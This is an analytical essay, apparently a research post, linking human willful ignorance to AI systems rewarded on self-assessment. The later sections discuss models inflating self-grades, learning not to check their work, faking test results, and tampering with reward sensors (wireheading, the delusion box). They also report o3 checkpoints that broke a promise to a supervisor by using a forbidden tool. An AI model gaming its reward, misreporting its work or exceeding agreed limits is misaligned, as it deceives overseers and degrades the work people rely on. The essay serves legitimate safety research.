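Larson and Capra had only 54 participants, half of them dictators, so the percentages are imprecise. Still, laziness about clicking cannot explain their result. Other evidence suggests that ignorance depends heavily on how the choice to look is presented. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) describes an experiment in which ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when the payoffs were shown unless people declined to see them. In another experiment, putting the decision to look on a separate screen reduced ignorance substantially.

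Researchers have often estimated the role of self-image as the share of people who stay ignorant minus the share who act selfishly when they know the payoffs. In Dana and colleagues' data, this gap is 44 − 26 = 18 percentage points. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, object that the gap can be too small or too large. It leaves out selfish people, who may avoid information to feel better about a choice they would have made anyway. It also wrongly counts generous people who may overlook the button and then be pleased to keep the extra money.

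Exley and Kessler therefore added a version in which the dictator's payoff went to a third person. The dictator gained nothing from either option, so someone who wanted to feel fair could look and then choose whatever seemed fair. Anyone who still did not look must have had another reason. Across six studies with 6,421 participants, people avoided information more often when their own money was at stake, so self-image does play a part, but less than half as large a part as the usual gap would suggest. Raising the stakes tenfold did not change this conclusion. The rest may come from inattention, confusion, laziness or a dislike of trading one person's interests off against another's.

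This is the best evidence on how much information avoidance is due to self-image, though the estimate could be too low. People may be less attentive to a decision that cannot affect their own earnings, in which case inattention would be more common in the added version than in the original. Inattention also doesn't easily explain why people look more once their choice is fixed, or why some pay not to look. Van der Weele (2013), in *Inconvenient Truths*, found that the size of the possible benefit to others had little effect on whether people looked. But according to Grossman and Hua, people avoid information less when acting fairly costs them less. This fits the view that people avoid information to have an excuse better than the view that they are lazy, because the effort of looking stays the same.

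*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% avoided easily available information about how their actions would affect others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received the information automatically. Vu and colleagues consider the results consistent with people seeking excuses to protect their self-image. The averages alone are not enough to establish the motive, and results varied a lot between studies. In 14 of the studies that used Dana and colleagues' game, Grossman and Hua found ignorance rates between 16% and 73%. Norwegian participants showed no effect, and small changes in the wording of the question could have large effects.

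### Doubt about the rule

Dictators might also be unsure what decency requires. One rule is that people should not knowingly harm others, and another is that they should find out whether their choices harm others. Someone who stays ignorant and takes the extra dollar has broken only the second rule. Exley and Kessler cite studies in which observers judged selfish people who had avoided the information less harshly than those who had known the consequences. Many people therefore seem to treat ignorance as a partial defence.

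Some of the avoidance probably does come from this kind of doubt. Grossman and Hua report that information about what other people do, or consider acceptable, can make people more willing to look. In one study, merely asking participants about other people's beliefs greatly reduced ignorance, though it is unclear why. But someone who thought looking was optional would have no reason to pay to avoid it. Paying suggests that the person expects the information to create an obligation they want to escape.

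*Avoiding the cost of your conscience* (Rimbaud and Soldà, 2024) applied this distinction to other people's expectations. A traveller with objective preferences cares about falling short of what the driver really expects, so she should want to find out what he expects. If her preferences are subjective, she cares only about falling short of what she believes he expects, so she has a reason to choose information that might let her believe he expects little.

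Their online experiment used a trust game in which the first player could take a sure payment or give it up and let the second player divide $2. The sure payment was equally likely to be 15 or 75 cents, and the second player did not know which. A first player who gives up 75 cents presumably expects more in return than one who gives up 15. Second players said how much they would return in each case, and agreed to return the average of the two amounts if they never learned which case applied. Of the 98 who thought that a first player giving up 75 cents would expect more, 43 also returned more in that case, an average of 88 cents compared with 53 in the 15-cent case.

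These players then got an unexpected chance to learn the size of the payment from four envelopes, two silver and two gold. If the payment was low, one silver envelope contained a note revealing this, and if it was high, one gold envelope did. The others were empty. Players could open one silver envelope, one gold envelope or one of each. Opening both colours gave the best chance of learning the truth. Opening only silver could reveal the convenient news that the payment was low, but couldn't reveal that it was high.

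| Envelopes opened | Returned more when the payment was high | Returned the same in both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Silver only | 60% | 18% |
| Gold only | 19% | 29% |
| One of each | 21% | 53% |

Most of the players who seemed to care about expectations therefore searched as people with subjective preferences would, while about a fifth searched as people with objective preferences would. Rimbaud and Soldà attribute the gold-only choices mostly to confusion, because those choices became much rarer when the analysis excluded people who had not found the instructions extremely clear.

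A Bayesian reasoner could not lower the expectation she had to meet in this way. If the payment is low, a single silver envelope contains a note revealing this half the time, so the overall chance of finding the note is one in four. An empty envelope should lower the probability of a low payment from one half to one third, and a player who took this into account would then return about 76 cents. By the average-belief rule, the average amount she returned would still be about 71 cents (0.25 × 53 + 0.75 × 76), the same as without any envelope.

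In the experiment, players could treat an empty envelope as no news, because anyone who remained uncertain returned the simple average of their two amounts. Opening only the silver envelope therefore reduced the average return from about 71 cents to 66. Rimbaud and Soldà designed the experiment this way because, in their theory, people distinguish only between knowing that someone expects little, knowing that they expect a lot, and not knowing. If an empty silver envelope convinced players that the other person expected a lot, then under the theory they would prefer to have no information at all.

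The experimenters imposed this rule, so the result does not show that people misread empty envelopes on their own. It does show that many people who return more to those who expect more will still choose the source that can only lower what they have to return. Saving money is an obvious motive. The players with the most to save were not significantly more likely to open only silver, but the comparison included just 43 players and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

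## What it means to reward an AI system for judging itself successful

Economists had written down what the traveller cared about, so they could work out when she would try to find out what the driver expected. AI developers know what the reward depends on because they wrote its formula, but they have to learn by experiment what the trained system prefers, if it prefers anything.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes the purest kind of self-assessment reward, in which the score does not depend on any correct answer, real outcome or human judgement. Other methods combine the model's confidence with a separate test of correctness. Developers are interested in self-assessment rewards because correct answers are expensive to collect, and in some specialised fields few people can supply them.

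### Where the self-assessment comes from

The self-assessment can come from at least five places. In each case, the policy can raise it without doing better work.

| Source of the estimate | What earns a high reward | How it can rise without better work |
|---|---|---|
| Stated grade | A high mark that the model gives itself | The model writes a higher mark |
| Confidence | Text to which the model gives high probability | The model writes more predictable text |
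| Agreement | An answer that matches most of the model's other answers | The model gives the same answer every time |
| Learned value estimate | A high prediction of eventual success | The model steers towards work that the predictor overrates |
| Internal state | Internal activity that a probe reads as success | The activity changes but the work does not |

A stated grade is the easiest to raise. If a frozen copy of the model grades the answers, training cannot change the grader, but the model can still learn to write answers that the copy overrates.

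Confidence rewards use the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). One common measure is entropy, which is minus the sum of p × ln(p), where p is the probability of each token. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. A reward equal to minus the average entropy therefore favours text for which the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens at each step, whether or not the text is correct.

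Agreement rewards usually work by majority vote. Suppose a model answers a sum ten times, giving 12 six times and 15 four times. Each answer of 12 gets a reward of 1 and each answer of 15 gets 0, even if 15 is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that confidence and agreement rewards both "sharpen" the model, making it more likely to give the answers it already favoured. This helps if those answers are usually right.

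Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that Caplin and Leahy used to penalize wishful thinking. The solution also has the same form. If β is the weight on the penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With a multiplier of 10, the probability of answering 12 rises from 60% to about 94%. The model has received no new evidence about the sum, but it will appear much more confident if confidence is measured by how often its answers agree.

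A learned value estimate predicts how likely an unfinished answer is to succeed. Many training algorithms subtract this prediction from the actual reward, so a high prediction earns nothing. Developers could instead reward each step by how much it changes the estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.4, rises to 0.9 halfway through and falls to 0 when the answer turns out to be wrong. The changes of +0.5 and −0.9 add up to −0.4. The mistaken rise in the middle cancels out because the last value is the true outcome. If the last value is only another estimate, the model can gain by finishing with something that looks successful. News utility adds up changes in belief in a similar way.

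### Evidence that models estimate their own success

A model can contain an estimate of its success without stating it. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe could make useful predictions before the model began its answer, and did about as well when it read less than 1% of the neurons in a layer.

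The early predictions were only moderately accurate. Predictions made at the end of the answer mostly scored above 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues also found neurons that tracked changes in the chance of success at each step. These neurons' activity peaked at unexpected progress and dipped at mistakes. They called them "dopamine neurons" by analogy with the brain, but the result concerns prediction and isn't evidence of pleasure.

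A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Xu and colleagues switched off the 1% of neurons in a layer that best predicted success. In one model, this reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried. When they switched off random neurons instead, accuracy was 74.6%. Switching off the selected neurons in one of these layers had little effect on the recall of facts. These neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but they may be doing something other than estimating success. Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with ones that are simply very active.

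There is therefore good evidence that models have internal estimates, but weaker evidence that they use them to guide their behaviour. A developer could still base a reward on the probe's reading, even if the model had not used that information before.

### Reward, behaviour and goals

It is easy to run together three claims about a model that grades itself:

- Its reward depends on its grade.
- Training makes it behave in ways that raise its grade.
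- It wants a high grade.

A developer can confirm the first claim by reading the training code, and test the second by comparing the model's grades with the true quality of its work throughout training. Neither result would establish the third, because a model might write "1" after every answer out of habit, as it might end every sentence with a full stop.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning would probably not produce agents whose main goal is reward, because reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to it.

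Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at those moments probably concern rubbish, so training strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button could replace its interest in rubbish with an interest in buttons.

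One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care only about reproducing. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. For example, if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward.

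Turner also rejects an appeal to theorems showing that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, because these theorems assume that the agent explores enough to find it. A person can avoid becoming addicted to a drug by never trying it, and a capable agent might likewise never try seizing its own reward.

In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expected to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour the first policy. He thought incomplete exploration could produce an agent that cares about the task instead only if the reward matched the task perfectly. Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, disagreed with Christiano about exploration but would have softened Turner's conclusion to say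 that agents will not *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

Christiano's objection is especially strong for self-assessment rewards, because the grade a system gives itself can easily differ from the quality of its work. But the objection supports the second claim more than the third. If a system is rewarded simply for writing a high number, a habit of writing high numbers earns as much reward as a desire for reward would.

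Turner's essay also left open how its argument applies to language models pretrained on large amounts of text. These models can know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already reason about reward, and training could then strengthen that reasoning.

### When training produces reward-seeking

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) puts both sides of this dispute into one framework. Training favours any pattern of computation whose behaviour earns reward, and several kinds of pattern can earn the maximum. One system might pursue reward itself, another might pursue it to gain power later, and a third might have a collection of habits that each work in a particular setting. All three could behave identically in training.

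Whether a model develops separate habits or a general pursuit of reward depends partly on where it starts, what it happens to try, and how varied its tasks are. Separate habits can be enough when training uses only a few kinds of reward, but they fail in unfamiliar settings, where a system that works out what the grader rewards can still do well. *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026) notes that pursuing reward is also a simple goal that requires no further purpose.

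Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They define reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. To change those beliefs, they trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another learned the reverse.

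The conflict between the grader and leadership matters because a model that learned only that the grader rewarded a behaviour might infer that people liked it too, and adopt it to please them.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
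|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In separate tests of coding style, the influence of the grader's preferences grew much more than that of other authorities, which suggests that the gap didn't grow only because later versions had absorbed the documents better. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared a different model with a version of it that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

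This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make behaviour depend on beliefs about reward, although the trend over training comes from a single run. The measure does not distinguish a system that values reward for its own sake from one that uses reward to get something else. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a report for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that reasoning about grading and oversight also grew during o3's training, while successful cheating in the training tasks stayed very rare. They warn that such reasoning may be hard to classify as a goal in itself or a means to one.

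These experiments concerned what models believed an outside grader would reward. A similar method could test a model that had learned to inflate its own grades. Researchers could teach one copy of the model that its own grades determine its reward, and another copy that only outside tests determine it. If only the first copy kept inflating its grades, that would suggest reward-seeking. If both copies kept inflating them, the cause could be habit or a desire for high grades. To distinguish these, researchers could change the task so that getting a high grade required an unfamiliar action, which a habit would be unlikely to produce.

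### Learning not to check

A system could learn to avoid evidence without wanting to avoid it. Suppose a model sometimes checks its work before grading it. On the same questions, it gives unchecked work 0.9 on average and checked work 0.7. If c is the probability that it checks, its average reward is

0.7c + 0.9(1 − c) = 0.9 − 0.2c.

The average reward rises as the model checks less often. If it checks half the time, the average is 0.8, with unchecked answers scoring 0.1 above that and checked answers 0.1 below. Training therefore makes the model less likely to check. This can happen even if the model doesn't dread a bad grade or predict that checking will lead to one.

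In the simplest version of this training, the model has one adjustable number, the log-odds of checking. Each update changes this number in proportion to c(1 − c) × (0.7 − 0.9), so checking declines fastest when the model checks about half the time, and more slowly as checking becomes rare.

Whether this harms the work depends on how good the answers really are. Suppose checking lets the model correct some mistakes.

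| | True quality | Average self-grade | Grade inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked work | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Checked work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

As the model goes from checking half the time to never checking, its average grade rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while the true quality of its work falls from 0.65 to 0.6. In general, training discourages checking when

inflation without checking − inflation with checking > improvement in quality from checking.

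Training discourages checking when the model overrates unchecked work and checking reduces the overrating by more than it improves the work. Overconfidence alone doesn't have this effect, because if the model overrated checked work by 0.3 as well, checked answers would score 1.0 and training would encourage checking.

The square-root patient had accurate beliefs and refused a test because her anticipatory utility was concave. The AI system's reward is linear because it equals the grade the system gives itself. By the average-belief rule, a Bayesian reasoner's grade would stay the same on average after a check that only revealed information, and would rise if the check also led to corrections. A fall in the average grade from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore means that the unchecked grades were too high, unless checking made the work worse or the grading too harsh.

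A comparison of the grades a model gives its checked and unchecked answers has to use the same questions for both. A model that checks mainly when a question is hard will give its checked answers lower grades because those questions are harder. Some training algorithms deal with this by comparing several answers to the same question, but a researcher who looked only at the overall averages could mistake the effect of difficulty for a penalty on checking.

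Confidence rewards may discourage second thoughts more directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch* that models used words such as "but" and "wait" less often as they were trained to be confident. These words often appear where a model is unsure how to continue, so the reward can penalise reconsidering even when reconsidering would not make the model less confident in its answer. But the models might just have been writing more tersely, so this is weaker evidence than a model's refusal to run a useful check.

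### The comparison with human motivated reasoning

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a similar explanation for people in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Someone mauled by lions should learn not to go back to lion country. But if the visual system learned the same way, the fright of seeing a lion would teach it not to recognise lions. Alexander therefore proposed that this kind of reinforcement shapes the parts of the brain that choose actions and has little effect on the parts that work out what is true.

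Some activities fall between the two. Turning to see whether a yellowish blob is a lion is an action, but its purpose is to find something out. The same is true of opening a budgeting program when one is probably behind on taxes. If reinforcement fully controlled how people thought about their taxes, they could learn to believe the taxes were done, and even a little control (Alexander suggests 5%) could be enough for them to learn not to check.

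Alexander presents this as speculation. A reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* objects that the brain learns a map of which situations are valuable and then acts on the map, which is more than simple reinforcement. On that view, an accurate map would favour turning to look, because an unseen lion is more dangerous than a seen one. People would avoid looking only if the map was wrong or gave too much weight to the immediate fright.

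Acting and finding out are even less separate in a language model that grades itself, because the same network writes the answer, decides whether to check it and chooses the grade. Training on the reward can change all three. The model could learn to give itself full marks every time, which is the equivalent of believing that its taxes are done. Checked and unchecked work would then earn the same reward, so training would no longer discourage checking. Freezing the grader prevents the model from learning to inflate its grades, but training will still discourage checking if the grader overrates unchecked work.

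### The argument that avoidance transfers

These points can be combined into an argument that a system trained on self-assessment rewards will learn to avoid evidence about its own work.

1. The reward rises with the system's self-assessment. *Objection:* many training methods also reward correct answers, and this may outweigh the self-assessment.
2. The system controls whether it gets evidence that could change its self-assessment. *Objection:* developers can run every check automatically. The system might then learn to discount bad results, but that would be motivated belief rather than avoidance.
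3. On the same questions, the system's self-assessment is higher on average when it skips a check than when it runs one. *Objection:* this will not happen if the system's unchecked grades are accurate, and checking may raise its grades by improving its work.
4. Training makes an action more common when it earns more reward than the alternatives. *Objection:* training cannot reinforce an action that the system never tries, and learning from other tasks may push the other way.
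5. The resulting habit extends to checks that are free and useful. *Objection:* the system may only have learned to write shorter answers, or to skip one particular kind of check.

The first two premises describe how developers set up the training, so reading the code and knowing which tools the system has is usually enough to tell whether they hold. The third and fifth need experiments. The fourth can be proved mathematically in the simple model with one adjustable number, because the two rewards determine the direction of each average update. Experiments are needed to find out whether it also holds in a large network, where one update affects behaviour on many tasks.

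None of the premises is about what the system wants, so the argument could succeed even if Turner is right about goals. If the third premise were false, the argument would fail even with evidence of reward-seeking. Researchers can test that premise before training by having the model grade answers to the same questions with and without a compulsory check. If checking does not lower the grades, a reward based on them gives the model no incentive to stop checking.

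## When a reasoner rewarded for its own beliefs would avoid evidence

A system that overrates its unchecked work can learn to stop checking. A Bayesian reasoner does not have this bias, because it expects its beliefs to be right on average. If a reward based on self-assessment can lead even this reasoner to avoid evidence, the reward itself causes the problem, and more accurate grading would not fix it.

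No trained system is a perfect Bayesian. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) study perfect Bayesians partly because intelligent agents have an incentive to come closer to that ideal, but they warn against reading too much into the results when considering neural networks, which update imperfectly. The results also concern agents whose goal is the reward itself. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats predicting an agent's goals from its training as a problem that still needs a theory.

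### A reward in proportion to belief

Suppose a reasoner can do a job in two ways, and its reward is the probability it assigns at the end to the job having succeeded. Given what it knows now, the first way has a 60% chance of success and the second 80%. Evidence may later raise or lower its belief, but by the average-belief rule its expected final belief is 0.6 for the first and 0.8 for the second. It therefore chooses the second, as it would if the reward were 1 for success and 0 for failure.

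A Bayesian reasoner rewarded in proportion to its believed chance of success makes the same choices as one rewarded for actual success, because every plan has the same expected value under both rewards. The rewards can still differ on a single occasion. If a job fails without the reasoner noticing, and it puts the chance that the job succeeded at 80%, it earns 0.8 under the belief reward and nothing under the outcome reward.

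Researchers in automated planning have a general version of this result. They describe an agent that cannot fully observe the world as facing a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, and its rewards normally depend on the real state and on its actions. In 2010, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, let the reward depend on the agent's belief instead. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, states when this makes no difference. The problem is an ordinary POMDP if, for each action,

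reward for a belief = sum over states of (probability of the state × reward in that state).

A reward of this form is linear in the agent's probabilities. This makes it the expected value of an ordinary reward, so it gives the agent no new reason to seek or avoid evidence.

The equivalence uses the reasoner's own probabilities. If it starts out 90% sure of success on jobs that succeed 70% of the time, it will expect its belief to stay at 90% on average, but over many jobs the evidence will lower that average. Training responds to what actually happens, so the equivalence carries over to training only if the starting beliefs match the real frequencies.

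### Four rewards for the same piece of code

A system has written some code and believes, correctly, that the code has a 0.7 chance of working. It can run a free test that shows for certain whether the code works. If the code fails, the system can attempt one repair, which works with probability r, but it cannot test again. The probability it finally assigns to the code working is therefore 0.7 if it skips the test, 1 if the code passes, and r if the code fails and the system attempts the repair.

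If the reward is a straight-line function equal to the final belief p, skipping the test earns 0.7 and running it earns 0.7 + 0.3r on average. Testing earns more on average whenever r is above 0, which is also when it makes working code more likely.

If the reward is instead √p, skipping earns √0.7, or about 0.837, and testing earns 0.7 + 0.3√r. The two are equal when r is about 0.21, and below that skipping earns more. If r is 0.1, for example, testing would raise the chance of working code from 70% to 73% but lower the expected reward from 0.837 to 0.795. The patient with the square-root utility likewise gave up a useful test to protect a hopeful belief.

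A developer could also reward certainty. Molloy gives the example of rewarding the distance between the agent's belief and an even spread over all the possibilities. If the only possibilities are success and failure, and p is the probability the system assigns to success, this distance is |2p − 1|, which is 0 when p is one half and 1 when the system is certain either way. Or the developer could reward accuracy, with a score of minus the squared difference between p and the result (1 for success and 0 for failure). A system with p = 0.7 scores −0.09 if the code works and −0.49 if it doesn't, so by its own belief it expects an average score of −0.21.

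| Reward | Skip the test | Test, repair never works | Test, repair works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in success, p | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Square root, √p | 0.837 | 0.70 | 0.912 |
| Certainty, \|2p − 1\| | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy, squared error | −0.21 | 0 | −0.075 |

The certainty and accuracy rewards favour testing even if the system can do nothing about a failure. But neither reward depends on whether the code works. After a failed test, the system is certain that the code is broken, and a repair with an even chance of working would leave it unsure. If repair is optional, both rewards therefore favour leaving the bug in place. A developer who wants the code to work would also have to reward the system for working code.

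Araya-López and colleagues had in mind tasks such as surveillance, where the whole aim is to know something. An agent can locate a hidden object without ever seeing it, by ruling out every other location, but an ordinary reward based on the current state and action cannot credit the agent for doing so. They consider the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a properly specified problem should never need a reward based on beliefs. They reply that designers sometimes want to separate looking for information from using it, especially when nobody knows what the search will find.

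They also prove that if the reward curve bends up, so does the value of acting optimally over any number of steps. Free evidence therefore cannot lower the agent's expected reward at any stage. A reward curve that bends down can also be useful. Molloy mentions privacy-preserving control, in which engineers want to keep uncertainty high. If the coding system received minus its certainty as its reward, it would get −0.4 by skipping the test and −1 by running it with no chance of repair, so it would avoid the test by design.

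### Declaring certainty

These calculations assume that the reward depends on what the system believes, but a developer usually has to rely on what it reports, and it can report any number. Under the straight-line, square-root and certainty rewards, reporting certain success earns the maximum reward of 1. A system that always reports this has no reason to give up anything, however small, for a test.

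The accuracy reward is different because it compares the report with what happens. Declaring certain success scores 0 when the code works and −1 when it fails, an average of −0.30, which is worse than the −0.21 for honestly reporting 0.7. In general, if the true probability is p and the system reports b, its expected score is

−(b − p)² − p(1 − p).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which here is 0.3², or 0.09. The second is the penalty for being uncertain, which the system can reduce only by getting evidence.

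A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities against outcomes so that stating one's true probability scores best on average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected score of someone who believes Q and states P. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. The stricter condition matters because a rule that gave everyone the same score would be proper, but lying would not lower anyone's score. Statisticians often reverse the sign so that a low score is good, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) reports that most recent work does so.

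Comparing a report with the outcome is not enough to make a score proper. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the report and the result, not its square. If a system believes its code has a 0.7 chance of working and reports 0.7, the penalty is 0.3 when the code works and 0.7 when it fails, an average of 0.42 by the system's own estimate. Reporting 1 lowers that average to 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

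Gneiting and Raftery also prove that if a scoring rule is proper, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the forecaster's beliefs. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, with reports in place of actions. A Bayesian reasoner rewarded by a proper scoring rule therefore has no reason to avoid free evidence. If the rule is strictly proper, any free evidence that might change the reasoner's beliefs raises its expected score.

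This protection requires that somebody eventually finds out whether the code works, and that the system cannot rig the result. For example, before writing anything, the system could decide to write a program that cannot run and predict that it will fail. Its score would be a perfect 0, which is better than the score it could expect from an honest attempt with a 0.7 chance of success.

### The delusion box

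Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider agents that completely control what they observe. A delusion box between the agent and the world changes the agent's observations according to a program that the agent chooses. At first, the box leaves the observations unchanged. The agents are idealised learners that consider every computable explanation of what they have seen, which no real computer could do. Ring and Orseau offer arguments about these agents more often than full proofs.

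An agent that maximises an observed reward will program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. Here r̄ is the reward the agent would expect if the box existed and it left the box alone. If r̄ is 0.7, the threshold is about 77%.

An agent whose goal is to make a particular observation will use the box to show itself that observation. In the model, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If actually reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it with the box takes three, the agent should use the box if it thinks the chance that the box exists is greater than 1 in 128. An agent rewarded for predicting its observations will also use the box, because the box lets it replace a complicated world with a simple pattern. The system that writes broken code to improve its accuracy score does something similar.

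Ring and Orseau found one exception, an agent that tries to rule out as many explanations of its environment as possible. The box's output gives this agent no information about the world behind it, so an ideal version would not keep using the box.

Some agents can use the delusion box and still observe their environment. The reward-maximising agent can overwrite its reward and leave its other observations alone, but the agents that seek a goal or good predictions have to replace the observations themselves. Ring and Orseau compare these last two agents to people on drugs. They then let the environment alter or delete the agent's code, which gives the agent a reason to keep watching for threats. In a simplified case, the reward-maximising agent can have full reward for as long as its code remains intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that only wants to survive.

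All of these agents gain because their reward depends on an observation. If the coding system's reward were its Bayesian belief that the code works, it would gain nothing from a faked pass, because it would know the result was fake and its belief would stay at 0.7. But under the square-root reward, keeping its belief at 0.7 may give the highest expected reward. If a developer made the test compulsory and repair were impossible, faking the result would preserve an expected reward of 0.837, compared with 0.70 from the real test. Compulsory checks therefore prevent avoidance only if the system cannot interfere with the results it sees.

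### Using reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to remove an agent's incentive to wirehead, their term for getting a high reward by tampering with the reward signal. In value reinforcement learning, the agent has several hypotheses about what its designer wants and treats the signal as evidence about which one is right. It then tries to do well according to the hypothesis it ends up with, instead of maximising the signal.

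This change does not solve the problem by itself. In one of their examples, an agent playing chess thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Losing therefore has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent should choose the neutral position. But suppose the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to always report a reward of 1. If it interprets the report as though nobody had touched the sensor, it will become certain that losing was good and credit itself with a value of 1.

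The agent has raised its average belief that losing is good from one third to certainty, which no Bayesian who allowed for the tampering could do. Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions that pass a consistency check. For every state that an action might lead to, the agent must expect each possible reward with the same probability that its hypotheses about the designer imply. If the agent loses, those hypotheses imply a one-third chance of seeing a reward of 1, but the agent knows that its altered sensor will always show 1, so the check rules out this action.

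Everitt and Hutter prove that no permitted action changes the agent's average belief about what the designer wants. In their example, someone who wonders whether there is milk in the fridge should find out by seeing inside, not by deciding to look. Tampering is like holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. When the agent is restricted to permitted actions, the value of an action depends only on the state it leads to and the agent's present beliefs about what the designer wants, so a flattering signal does not increase it.

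The designer does not need to list every way the agent might tamper with its sensor. But the check catches only tampering that would distort the expected evidence. In the neutral chess position, a sensor stuck at 0 would pass the check, because the predicted reward there is 0 under both hypotheses. Everitt and Hutter answer that the agent would have nothing to gain from such tampering.

A small simulation tested the idea with five situations and four sensor settings, one of which always reported the maximum reward of 3. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose that setting. The restricted agent chose only actions that passed the check, and in most versions of the simulation, all of these actions left the sensor working normally. The theory covers only one action and one reward, and the designer has to supply starting beliefs consistent with the agent's predictions, which may be hard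 for a complex agent.

Everitt and Hutter also explain why the agent should judge its actions by what it will have learned. An agent that always pursued its current best guess about the designer's wishes would have a reason to avoid learning, even if it took no pleasure in its beliefs, because new evidence would make its future self pursue something else.

A later paper by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and describes designs that remove the incentive for each. A system that grades its own code would tamper with the reward function by changing the marking scheme, and with the inputs by changing the test report that the scheme uses.

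### Steering what one learns about one's own reward

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, show that an agent can avoid evidence without touching a sensor, by not asking a question. Their example is a child who learns what career to pursue by asking a parent. If the answer is "banker", the child gets a reward of 10 for reaching a pile of money. If it is "doctor", the child gets 1 for reaching a stethoscope. Each move subtracts 0.1. The first answer determines which career is right, and until the child asks, each career has an equal probability of being right.

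Suppose both parents would say "doctor", and the agent has learned to predict this. If it asks the nearer parent and then fetches the stethoscope, it gets 0.7. If it goes straight to the money without asking, it credits itself with half of 10, less a penalty of 0.1 for one move, or 4.9. It therefore doesn't ask, and since medicine was the right career, its true reward is −0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on several versions of this problem. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary agent with one whose reward depended on what the mother would say if asked.

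| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Reward it credits itself with | Its true reward | Reward of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Walks to the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

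When the parents disagree in a predictable way, the ordinary agent makes a trip to hear an answer it can already predict, because the trip makes the answer official. It would do better to go straight to the money, whichever career was right. The agent can therefore seek useless evidence as well as avoid useful evidence, depending on which gives it the easier goal.

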